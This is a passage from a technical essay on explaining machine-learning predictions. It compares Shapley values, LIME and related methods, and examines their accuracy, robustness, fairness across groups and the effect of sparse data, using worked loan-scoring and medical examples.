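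Most features are less closely linked than two copies of the same income, and the advisor needs to know which features, when changed, also change others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes assumptions about these causal links in the calculation. In its two-feature linear example, the result equals the marginal values if the features only share a common cause, and the conditional values if each influences the other. Someone has to supply these assumptions, because the correlations in the bank's records are consistent with both possibilities.

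Neither definition gives the refused applicant a target. Her attributions added up to −22, but she needed only 15 more points to get the loan. Neighbourhood SHAP would compare her with similar applicants, many of whom the bank also refused. A counterfactual explanation is better for setting a target, if it is realistic and changes only what she can change. Freiesleben and König point out that such advice should leave out age, which people can't change, but that an explanation for someone contesting a decision as discriminatory should include it.

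### Learning about a disease

A medical researcher looking for signs of a disease wants to learn about patients rather than one particular model. If two blood markers always rise together, the data can't show which one matters, and splitting the credit equally reflects that. Frye and colleagues show why conditional values suit this purpose. As a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, $v(S)$ approaches the probability of the outcome given the features in $S$, so each feature receives credit for how well it predicts. They checked this on the drug-use survey by training a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of questions. The gains in accuracy from adding a question matched its conditional importance in the original forest.

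The researcher can also share credit among correlated features by choosing a different model. In the leukaemia experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced their sparse linear model with an elastic net, which penalises large weights and so tends to spread weight over correlated genes. Marginal values then recovered more of the 40 relevant genes than with the sparse model. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. For the two equal features, an elastic net would choose weights close to 1, for which marginal and conditional values agree.

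Even an attribution that stays close to the data may not show how a feature relates to the disease. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* simulated outcomes that depended linearly on the features, and found that SHAP and LIME often got even the direction of an effect wrong. This happened with accurate models and independent features, where marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same. For SHAP, the main reason is that attributions are measured relative to the average. The refused applicant's income received −20 because it was below average, although a higher income raises the score. Dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its average helped, but the paper still recommends using explanations only to suggest hypotheses.

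Questions about treatment are harder. Frye and colleagues suggest reading one of their simulations as a disease in which sicker patients receive more treatment. Suppose that doctors decide on treatment by severity alone, and that a model has learned these death rates exactly:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, untreated | 45% | 10% |
| Mild, treated | 5% | 5% |
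| Severe, untreated | 5% | 60% |
| Severe, treated | 45% | 50% |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. For a severe, treated patient, the model estimates a 50% risk of death, about 20 percentage points above the average. Conditional values attribute 13 of those points to severity and 7 to treatment, because treated patients are usually sicker. Marginal values attribute 24 points to severity and −4 to treatment, correctly showing that treatment lowers the risk.

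A researcher who wants to know whether the treatment works needs the marginal calculation, including its unusual combinations, and needs the model's estimates for those combinations to be right. Among 100 patients, about five would be severe and untreated. If two of them died instead of three, and the model's estimate for such patients fell from 60% to 40%, the marginal attribution to treatment would change from −4 to 2. The conditional attribution would change only from 7 to 9, and would still have the wrong sign.

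## When an explanation is accurate

If two of the severe, untreated patients had died instead of three, the attribution to treatment would have described the model correctly but misdescribed the treatment. Step 3 of the argument requires evidence of a different failure, in which scarce data make an explanation misdescribe the model itself. Whether that happens depends partly on how researchers measure accuracy, which they also call fidelity or faithfulness.

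Some explanations can hardly misdescribe a model. An ICE curve plots the model's outputs, a gradient is the slope of the model's output, and anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual explanation with a single run. Surrogates and Shapley attributions condense many outputs into a few numbers, so they can misdescribe the model more easily.

### How the test inputs change the verdict

A surrogate $g$ is accurate to the extent that its outputs match those of the model $f$. A common measure is the weighted error

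$$\text{error}(g)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)}},$$

where $z$ runs over a set of test inputs and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ favours those near the explained input $x$. The analyst still has to choose the test inputs. They could be $x$ alone, artificial inputs around $x$, or real inputs around $x$.

In the example with two equal features, the model $f=x_1+x_2+10(x_1-x_2)^2$ agrees with $2x_1$ and the others on real inputs, because the last term is zero. Its output can be much higher on artificial inputs, where the features may differ. Suppose an analyst tests four surrogates around (0.8, 0.8), varying each feature from 0.6 to 1 and weighting all test inputs equally.

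| Surrogate | Error at the input | Error on real neighbours | Error on artificial neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, whatever the input | 0 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| $2x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| $x_1+x_2+0.27$ | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

LIME would return the last surrogate if it sampled these artificial inputs, because no other linear function has a smaller error on them. Yet that surrogate is wrong by 0.27 at every real input, including the one it is meant to explain. The constant is exact at the input but doesn't show what would change the output. The surrogate $2x_1$ matches the model exactly on real inputs, but it uses only the first feature, while the model responds equally to both at (0.8, 0.8). Testing on real inputs can't reveal this mistake because the two features are always equal in them.

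The error also measures something slightly different from what LIME shows users, which is the coefficients. These are 1 and 1 for both of the last two surrogates, so the extra 0.27 would do no harm here. If the artificial inputs were spread unevenly around (0.8, 0.8), they could distort the coefficients too.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, argue for testing on realistic inputs when the user wants to know how the model does the task it learned. A model can be erratic outside its training data, and a surrogate that fits the erratic part may fit realistic inputs less well. The usual measure takes a real input $x$, computes its surrogate $g_x$ and tests that surrogate on nearby points $x'$. They propose a mirrored version, which computes surrogates for the nearby points and tests each of them on the real input:

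$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[(f(x')-g_x(x'))^2\bigr]}_{\text{usual}}\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\bigr]}_{\text{mirrored}}$$

The mirrored test compares surrogates with the model only at real inputs. But if the explanation method fitted the surrogates using the model's outputs on artificial inputs, those outputs can still affect the result.

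### Guarantee regions

An average error doesn't show how far from the applicant a surrogate can be trusted. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) defines a box for each surrogate, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature. The surrogate is required to stay within a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ of the model in at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence.

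Suppose the bank uses the ReLU network whose slope drops from 1 to 0.5 at £95,000, and explains the score of someone who earns £90,000 and has no debt. The surrogate is 20 plus income in thousands of pounds. It is exact up to £95,000, and above that it overestimates the score by half a point for each extra £1,000. With a tolerance of two points, the box for income ends at about £99,000, so a user knows not to apply the surrogate to someone who earns £150,000.

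The method checks a box by drawing random points from it and comparing the surrogate with the model at each one. If more than 1% of the box's volume failed, the chance that 459 random points would all pass is below 1%. A box therefore meets the requirement if all 459 points pass. If any point fails, the method looks for a smaller box. The search usually involves many such tests, so each has to be somewhat stricter.

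Finding the largest possible box is much harder than checking one. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of model runs needed grows at least as fast as the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Their method looks for a large box that may not be the largest. It first finds limits for single features, then uses these to narrow the search as it combines features. On cancer data with 30 features, it needed about 245,000 runs. A simpler method, which expanded a small box step by step, used 1.7 million runs and found boxes about a third as wide on each feature.

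The boxes can also help users detect a misleading surrogate. Havasi and colleagues took surrogates that gave no weight to a feature and computed boxes for two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. On all five datasets, the boxes were much narrower along that feature for the model that used it. One box was small even though the surrogate was right, because the search had missed a larger one.

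A guarantee region depends on the model's shape, not on the amount of data. For the bank's linear formula, the box would fill the whole range of incomes and debts in the records, including the empty corner around an income of £16,000 and a debt of £40,000. The surrogate matches the model there, though no records support the model's score.

The guarantee also counts every part of the box equally, whether or not real inputs fall there. Real inputs whose two features are always equal lie on a line, which has no area, so a surrogate could pass the test and be wrong about all of them. Havasi and colleagues partly address this by measuring in simulations how much of the surrounding data cluster each box captured. With linear surrogates, the average was 82% for two features but only 53% for ten.

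### Checking explanations from outside

The bank can run its model on as many artificial inputs as it likes, but a regulator or a group of applicants may see only the bank's decisions and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many decisions such an outsider would need. They treat an explanation as a region $R_x$ around the applicant together with a simple classifier $g_x$ that imitates the model there. Its error is the share of real inputs in the region on which the two disagree:

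$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr].$$

Suppose a region contains one applicant in 2,000. An auditor with 4,000 decisions can expect two from that region, just as the bank could expect two records. Even if the explanation were wrong for 30% of the people in the region, it would match both decisions 49% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can't remove the problem by combining weak evidence from many regions. Let $\lambda$ be the share of real inputs in the smallest region. For any auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations that make it fail at least a third of the time unless it has roughly $1/\lambda$ decisions or more. They also give a procedure for which the number of decisions needed grows at about this rate, so the size of the smallest region largely determines how much data an audit needs.

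The region where an explanation is accurate can be tiny even for simple problems. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. Around any point on the outer sphere, a linear surrogate on a ball-shaped region must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the real inputs in that region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is about one input in 20,000 for 10 features and one in 69 trillion for 30. This happens because the spheres are curved, so collecting more training data wouldn't make the regions larger.

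Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, and that without it a group of users can never guarantee that explanations are accurate. They also accept that an explanation could pass the audit and still mislead people in some other way. Their proof doesn't cover Shapley values, which come without a region or a local classifier.

An auditor with access to the model could run Havasi and colleagues' test without any data. Measuring an explanation's error on real inputs still requires real applicants, though not their repayment records. Few applicants have incomes near £400,000, so an explanation for the applicant who does must either cover a wide range of incomes or be tested on almost nobody. Scarce data make inaccurate explanations harder to detect, but not necessarily more common.

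### Errors with unlimited data

Surrogates and Shapley values can also mislead where data are plentiful. Suppose a bank deducts two points for each £1,000 of debt, but only from applicants who earn at least £50,000. Half of applicants earn that much, the average debt is £4,000, and income and debt are independent, so the average deduction is four points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 loses nothing, so her attributions must add up to the four points by which she does better than average.

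If only her income is known, the expected deduction is 0. If only her debt is known, it is 10, because half of all applicants would lose 20 points with that debt. The Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0+4)+\tfrac12(0+10)=7,\qquad \phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac12(-10+4)+\tfrac12(0-0)=-3.$$

Her debt gets −3, although no change in debt would affect the score of anyone earning under £50,000, including her. The calculation is correct, since it also compares her with high earners. But she would naturally read the −3 to mean that her debt counted against her, which is false. A million records covering every combination of income and debt would give the same result.

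LIME can make a similar mistake. If its artificial incomes are spread evenly from £0 to £60,000, a sixth of them reach £50,000, the level at which debt starts to count, and the surrogate subtracts a third of a point for every £1,000 of debt. If they run from £10,000 to just under £50,000, the coefficient for debt is zero, which is correct for this applicant. Comparing her only with other low earners would also bring the Shapley value for debt to zero. Both errors arise because the explanation includes incomes at which the model treats debt differently than it does near the applicant's income.

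### Accuracy for different social groups

Several researchers have compared the accuracy of explanations between social groups. Minorities often have fewer training examples, so if scarce data made explanations inaccurate, explanations for minorities should tend to be less accurate. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explained logistic regressions and neural networks trained on four datasets. For each group, they measured how often the surrogate gave the same answer as the model at the explained input. The table gives the LIME results in percentage points. The last column uses ROC-AUC, which ignores whether the surrogate's outputs fall above or below 50%.

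| Data and groups | Gap in agreement, logistic regression | Gap in agreement, neural network | Gap in ranking, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, men and women | 2.4 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Law students, five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Intensive-care patients, men and women | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Defendants, two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The 20.6-point gap for the census data shrinks to 3.0 points in the last column. LIME's surrogates apparently put people in nearly the right order for both sexes, but put many more of one sex on the wrong side of the threshold. For the law students, the gap in ranking is still substantial.

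SHAP had no gap when it used every feature. This isn't evidence that its attributions are right, because in that case they always add up to the model's output. When the researchers limited SHAP to a subset of the features, gaps appeared.

These results give little support to the idea that scarce data causes the gaps in agreement. The census data had the largest gap and also the most people, 48,842, while the data on 6,150 defendants had much smaller gaps. This comparison is weak evidence because the datasets differ in many other ways. More directly, Balagopalan and colleagues found that the group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. Gaps also remained after they balanced the groups in the models' training data, but they did this by repeating records from the smaller group, which adds no data in regions that had none.

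Explanations were more equal across groups when the features revealed less about group membership. For the intensive-care patients, the researchers chose ten features that barely predicted sex, and the gaps in agreement for two kinds of global surrogate fell to 0.6 points or less. If men and women have similar feature values, a surrogate's errors should affect both about equally. But the gap in ranking still reached 6.6 points for one of the surrogates, so differences in feature values can't fully account for the gaps.

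Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested attributions more directly in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, using six explanation methods on three datasets. Their first measure applies to logistic regression and counts how many of an explanation's top five features are also among the model's five largest by weight. This count differed significantly between groups in 2 of 18 comparisons, both on German credit data, one with SHAP and one with integrated gradients.

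This measure can penalise correct attributions. The bank's formula gives debt twice the weight of income, but the refused applicant's income received an attribution of −20 and her debt −2, because her income was much further from the average. SHAP and integrated gradients take this distance into account, so their rankings can differ from a ranking by weight and still be correct.

For the second measure, Dai and colleagues added a little noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five and recorded how much the prediction changed. A large change suggests that the explanation missed something important. Groups differed significantly in 11 of 36 comparisons, 7 of them for neural networks. Chance alone would produce about two, although the comparisons weren't independent because they used repeated splits of the same three datasets. The measure also depends on how strongly the model responds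 to small changes in the features. If a network responds more strongly for one group, that group's explanations will score worse even if they rank every feature correctly.

### Fewer records or an empty region

Neither of these studies varied the amount of new data available about a group, but Mhasawade and colleagues did. In their simulations with a network that did not use group membership, the gap in LIME's agreement grew when part of the group's range was missing from the training data, but not when the group only had fewer records. Consistent with this, their abstract lists covariate shift, here meaning such a missing range, among the causes of larger gaps, but does not list small sample size.

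Poor generalisation where there is little overlap has been suggested as a cause of worse explanations, but a surrogate can imitate a wrong prediction as easily as a right one. A surrogate is less accurate when the model's function curves, or when many people lie near the decision threshold, where a small error changes the answer. Logistic regression helps to separate these two causes. Its boundary is always flat, so missing data can't have curved it, yet the gap between groups also grew when the model had group membership as an input. The missing records probably moved the boundary relative to the people in the test data, leaving a different share of each group close to it.

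Mhasawade and colleagues found much larger gaps in another simulation, where data was not scarce but the relationship between a measurement and the outcome differed between the groups. When this difference was strongest, the gap reached 27.63 points for a network without group membership as an input and 5.92 points for one with it. The measurement also differed between the groups, so the first network could probably often infer group membership from it and behave differently across each group's typical values. A linear surrogate covering both ranges of values would then fail, as it did for the bank that counted debt only above £50,000.

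Leaving out a variable with a strong effect on the outcome also widened the gap for the network, from 0.09 to 1.55 points. Again, the number of records stayed the same.

The results on real census data are less clear than the simulation results. The researchers removed men who worked long hours from the training data, lowering the overlap from 100% to 20%. The gap rose from 2.94 to 4.61 points or fell from 2.93 to 0.50, depending on whether the network had sex as an input. The gap could narrow without explanations improving, if they became worse for the group that had better ones.

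All these figures measure agreement only at the explained input, and only for LIME, so they give step 3 limited support. An empty region can make a surrogate less accurate if it changes the shape or position of the model's function, but having fewer records doesn't always do this. A complicated function can cause larger errors even where the training data covers every region well.

### Explainers that learn from data

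Scarce data affect an explanation's accuracy more directly when the explanation method itself has to learn from examples. Some methods fit their surrogates to a sample of real inputs instead of artificial ones, so they need enough real inputs close to those of the person whose prediction they explain.

Suppose the bank returns to its linear formula and has records of only two very high earners. One earns £380,000 and owes £10,000, and the other earns £420,000 and owes £20,000. The formula scores them 380 and 400. A surrogate that ignores debt and adds 190 to half the income in thousands matches both scores exactly, and a method designed to use few features might well choose it. The formula actually adds one point per £1,000 of income and deducts two per £1,000 of debt, so the explanation is wrong about both features. The model is itself linear, so the error comes entirely from the lack of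 examples. Running the model on one artificial applicant with an income of £400,000 and no debt would expose the error, because the surrogate gives 390 and the formula gives 420.

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse such surrogates can be on new inputs than on the sample they learned from. Using the mirrored error, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that

$$\text{error on new inputs}\;\le\;\text{error on the sample}+\rho_S\,\hat{\mathcal R}_S .$$

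The term $\hat{\mathcal R}_S$ measures how flexible each surrogate is and typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ for a sample of $m$ inputs. The factor $\rho_S$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if all the surrogates share one neighbourhood and $\sqrt m$ if no two overlap, in which case a larger sample no longer helps.

In a simple case where every neighbourhood contains a share $q$ of the data, $\rho_S=1/\sqrt q$. The last term is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{mq}$, where $mq$ is the number of examples in each neighbourhood, so it is five times larger with four examples than with 100. Wider neighbourhoods contain more examples, but each surrogate then has to fit more of the model, which usually raises its error on the sample. Li and colleagues report that on real regression data, the difference between the two errors shrank as the neighbourhoods widened. Their limit applies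 to the average over all inputs, so surrogates in sparse regions could be much worse.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer* showed in tests that dictionaries of a network's internal patterns have the same weakness. But an explainer and the model it explains can have sparse data in different regions. The bank can train the model only on people whose repayments it has seen, but it could train an explainer on everyone who ever applied, even those it refused, because the explainer needs only their details and the model's scores. If many people on £400,000 had applied but none had borrowed, the explainer could learn to describe their scores accurately, but the bank would still have no evidence that the scores were right.

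## When an explanation is robust, and why that is different from accuracy

SLDS LMU requires explanations to be robust as well as accurate. A robust explanation changes little when something it depends on changes slightly. Suppose the bank uses LIME to explain the score of an applicant who earns £30,000. To check robustness, it could explain the score of an almost identical applicant who earns £30,100 and compare the two explanations. It could also run LIME again on the first applicant with new artificial inputs or a different width, or retrain the model on slightly different records and explain her score again.

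An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Recomputing a gradient for the same input gives the same result, but the gradient can differ greatly between neighbouring inputs. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found no agreement on what "robustness" means, and *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) uses "stability" only for consistency across repeated runs. SLDS LMU calls changes from repeating the method "explanation uncertainty" and changes from replacing the model "process uncertainty".

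### Comparing similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and take the largest ratio among nearby inputs. If $g(x)$ is the explanation of $x$, their measure is

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{0<\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

This is an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change near a point. It is 0 if every nearby input gets the same explanation.

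The bank's ReLU network has a slope of 1 for income below £95,000 and 0.5 above. If the explanation is the gradient, it changes by 0.5 between applicants on £94,900 and £95,100. Dividing that change by the difference in their incomes, 0.2 thousand pounds, gives a ratio of 2.5. For applicants on £94,990 and £95,010 the ratio is 25, and it keeps growing as the two incomes approach £95,000 from opposite sides. For two applicants with incomes near £200,000 or £400,000, the ratio is 0 because the slope is constant there.

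The numbers also depend on the units. With income in pounds, the 2.5 becomes 0.0000025. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal for every purpose, and use the measure to compare methods. These comparisons also need care, because halving every attribution halves the ratio without changing which features matter.

On simulated data with two features, they found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. On handwritten digits, slight noise barely changed a network's predicted probability but changed the explanations a lot, LIME's most of all. They also altered a photograph of a bull mastiff in a way a person could hardly see. The network's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient-based map of important pixels looked very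 different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods that query the model on made-up inputs are less robust than gradient-based ones. Part of this difference may come from random sampling. Suppose the explanations from two LIME runs on the same input typically differ by 0.05. If an analyst draws new samples for an input only 0.001 away, the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input will be about 50, even if the model behaves identically at both inputs. To measure sensitivity to the input alone, the analyst has to reuse the same random draws or average over many runs.

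### Running LIME again

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, identify three sources of variation in LIME: its random sampling, its settings, and the input, because explanations make the model look more credible on some inputs than on others. To study the first two, they simulated data with eight features. The first three features divided the cases into six groups, and a different set of three features determined the outcome in each group. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group.

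The runs did not always select the same features. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the features that divided the cases and missed those that mattered within the group. When the researchers cut the sampling width to a tenth for a case in one of these groups, LIME found the group's own features. So the forest had learned these features, but the wider samples had hidden them by mixing cases from several groups.

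The third source is less clearly a fault of LIME. Zhang and colleagues explained a classifier that separated messages about electronics from messages about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one message, LIME consistently selected relevant words such as "crypto", but for another it selected uninformative ones. The second explanation may correctly describe a classifier that relied on poor evidence, just as the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues studied relied on the word "Posting".

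Zhang and colleagues also trained a forest to imitate a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. In repeated runs, LIME picked the same five features, including race and age, for both defendants they examined. The researchers considered these explanations trustworthy because they were consistent. Their own simulation gives reason for caution, because LIME favoured the dividing features over many runs there and still missed what mattered locally.

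Later researchers reduced the sampling variation by drawing more artificial inputs. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, test whether each feature's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance, and draw more inputs if so. If $n$ inputs give a p-value of $p$ and the target is $\alpha$, the method needs about

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

inputs, where $Z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. With 1,000 inputs, a p-value of 0.2 and a target of 0.05, that is about 3,800.

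They ran ordinary LIME and S-LIME 20 times each and compared the selected features using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table gives the average index for the top one to five features. One model was a random forest that diagnosed breast cancer from 30 features, and the other was a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600.

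| Features compared | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, LIME | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Cancer, S-LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, LIME | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Sepsis, S-LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the cancer explanations, the same two features kept swapping first place. The index ignores order within a list, so it was 0.61 for the top feature but 1 for the top two. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead averages the rank correlation between pairs of runs, which takes order into account.

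S-LIME's stability can require many more artificial inputs. Ordinary LIME used 1,000, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the forest and 100,000 for the network. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that running the model takes up most of the time, and that running it less to save time makes the inconsistency worse. If two features matter equally, as in the model $x_1+x_2$, no number of inputs will settle which ranks first. Zhou and colleagues also note that they control only the sampling variation. If the width is too large, more inputs would only make LIME return the wrong features more consistently.

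SHAP has the same problem when it estimates Shapley values by sampling, but not when it can calculate them exactly. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP perfectly stable on two datasets, where its attributions hardly varied between runs. But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found large differences between runs for one applicant in German credit data, even though the model was highly confident in its prediction.

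### Stable explanations that are wrong

Some ways of making explanations more stable also make them less accurate. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that replacing the full set of background records with a few cluster averages reduced the variation between runs, but could give attributions very different from those based on all the records.

The bank that deducts two points per £1,000 of debt from applicants earning at least £50,000 shows how an explanation can be robust but inaccurate. With all the records, an applicant who earned £30,000 and owed £10,000 had attributions of 7 for income and −3 for debt. Suppose the bank replaces the records with one average applicant, who earns £50,000 and owes £4,000. This average applicant loses eight points, although the average deduction over the real records is four. The original applicant's attributions become 14 and −6, which are twice the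 correct size but would be the same on every run because there is nothing left to sample.

Setting LIME's width involves a similar choice. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) found on a simple curve that widening the neighbourhood made the surrogate more stable but a worse fit to the model. Its method lets the user set the required fit, then looks for the greatest width that achieves it. The paper also describes a version of LIME that uses only training records. This version gives the same result every time but may fit the model badly where there are few records, as happened with the surrogate fitted to the bank's two very high earners.

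### Four combinations

An explanation can have either property without the other. Consider the model

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(100x),$$

whose output is always within 0.01 of $x$. Its exact slope is $1+\cos(100x)$, which swings between 0 and 2 as $x$ changes by about 0.03. The table compares four explanations that each give the user a slope.

| Slope given at $x$ | Largest change when $x$ moves by 0.03 | Largest error as a slope | Largest error in predicting $f$ at $x+0.1$ |
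|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| $1+\cos(100x)$ | 2 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.42 |
| $1-\cos(100x)$ | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |

The steady slope of 1 is robust, and it is accurate if the user wants to predict the model's outputs. The exact slope is accurate at the input itself but not robust. A slope of 5 everywhere is perfectly robust but inaccurate, both as a slope and for predicting outputs. The last explanation, which would result from computing the slope about 0.03 away from the right input, is not robust and gives a slope of 0 where the true slope is 2. At a distance of 0.1, though, it predicts the outputs about as well as the exact slope does.

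All four combinations also occur outside this example:

- **Accurate and robust.** The gradient of the bank's linear formula is +1 for income and −2 for debt for every applicant, which describes the formula exactly.
- **Accurate but not robust.** The gradient of the ReLU network is correct on both sides of £95,000, but it changes abruptly there.
- **Robust but inaccurate.** Suppose the bank tells everyone it refuses that their income was too low. An applicant who earns £90,000 and owes £30,000 scores 50. Her income added 40 points compared with the average applicant and her debt took away 52, so the letter is wrong about her. It would still pass every robustness test.
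- **Neither.** In the sepsis network, two LIME runs typically shared only about two of their five top features. Even if both of those were correct, the two lists together would contain at least three wrong entries out of ten.

*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes how some maps of important pixels resemble the result of edge detection, which doesn't depend on the model.

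The steady slope and the exact slope are both defensible because they serve different purposes. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, measure accuracy by comparing slopes and by comparing outputs. They choose attributions by minimising a weighted sum of penalties for inaccuracy, lack of robustness and other faults. For $f$, giving robustness more weight would reduce the swings in the attributed slope and bring it closer to a steady 1. In the studies they cite, people checking a model against rules did better with accurate explanations, while people predicting its outputs for changed inputs did better with robust ones.

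SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over slightly noisy copies of the input, moves $f$'s explanation in the same direction. With noise of standard deviation 0.03, the averaged slope is $1+0.011\cos(100x)$, so it hardly changes with $x$. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites evidence that such smoothing makes gradient attributions less faithful. Here the averaged slope is less faithful as a measure of the exact slope, from which it differs by up to 0.99, but it predicts $f$'s outputs at points 0.1 away much better than the exact slope does.

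### Where an explanation ought to change

Robustness may be the wrong requirement when a model's behavior changes between similar inputs. *ExSum* (2022) argues that robustness generally conflicts with correctness, using the example of a decision tree that first checks whether one feature is above 3. Inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use entirely different features. If so, a correct explanation has to change between the two inputs.

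*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that robustness should help researchers find faithful explanations. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) supports part of this by proving that if an explanation changes much more than the model does, its error must be large for some nearby input. The slopes of 2 and 0 for $f$ illustrate this, since neither predicts the outputs well at a distance of 0.1. Instability can therefore reveal an error, but a stable explanation can still be wrong, as the bank's standard letter shows.

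In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Rahnama (2023) warns that researchers often blame an explanation for instability that comes from the model, which can occur near a class boundary. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) show that explanations tend to be more robust for models whose predictions change smoothly as the input changes. A poor robustness score can therefore be due to the model. Rahnama adds that researchers have no agreed threshold for an acceptable score.

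If repeated runs on the same input and model give different explanations, the explanation method is at fault, because nothing else has changed. It is also at fault if it gives two applicants different slopes under the bank's linear formula, because that formula has the same slopes for every applicant.

The model is probably at fault in the bull mastiff example. The gradient correctly described how the network would respond to tiny changes in each pixel. But the features that distinguish a bull mastiff from other dogs don't change when a photograph changes imperceptibly, so the network was responding to something else as well.

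Sometimes explanations differ sharply between similar applicants even though neither the model nor the explanations are at fault. Suppose two applicants each owe £10,000, and one earns £49,900 while the other earns £50,100. If the bank deliberately counts debt only for applicants who earn at least £50,000, the slope for debt should be 0 for the first and −2 for the second. The ratio in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure is 10, but a smoother explanation would misinform both applicants.

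Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that how robust an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer tracing a fault needs to see the model's erratic responses, but someone studying the phenomenon needs its stable aspects, and may want the explanation to be more robust than the model. Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, cite a similar argument, that users often care more about persistent patterns than about a model's quirks. But a quirk and a real threshold look the same in the model's outputs. To distinguish them, the bank needs repayment records from both sides of the change, and in a sparse region it has few or none.

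### Robust explanations without data

Explanations can be most robust where there are no data. The bank's tree ensemble gives a score of 115 to every applicant who has no debt and earns more than its highest income threshold. At £400,000 the slope for income is 0, which describes the trees correctly. Someone on £150,000 gets the same slope and the same marginal Shapley values, because the trees treat the two incomes identically whatever the applicant's other features are. LIME also gives a slope of 0 at both incomes, provided its artificial incomes stay above the threshold. The explanation is accurate and perfectly robust, but it doesn't show whether people on £400,000 repay their loans more often than people on £150,000.

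A robustness test could even rate the trees' explanations worst where the bank has the most records. A tree places its thresholds between training examples, so its output can jump many times within the range of the data but stays constant beyond it. Mikriukov and colleagues found that explanations were less stable for inputs about which a forest was uncertain, but beyond the last threshold the explanations would be perfectly stable.

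The other models that fit the bank's data would also pass. At £400,000, an extra £1,000 of income adds 1 point in the linear model, 0.5 in the ReLU network, nothing in the trees, and no visible amount in the kernel method. Each model's slope stays the same between £390,000 and £410,000, so the Lipschitz measure is 0 for all four, even though they differ on whether extra income matters.

Refitting the model might be a better test because it changes how the model uses the data, but the analyst can isolate the effect of refitting only with a method that always gives the same explanation for the same model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which compares explanations from repeated training of equally accurate models, notes that SHAP meets this condition for logistic regression, while LIME adds its own variation.

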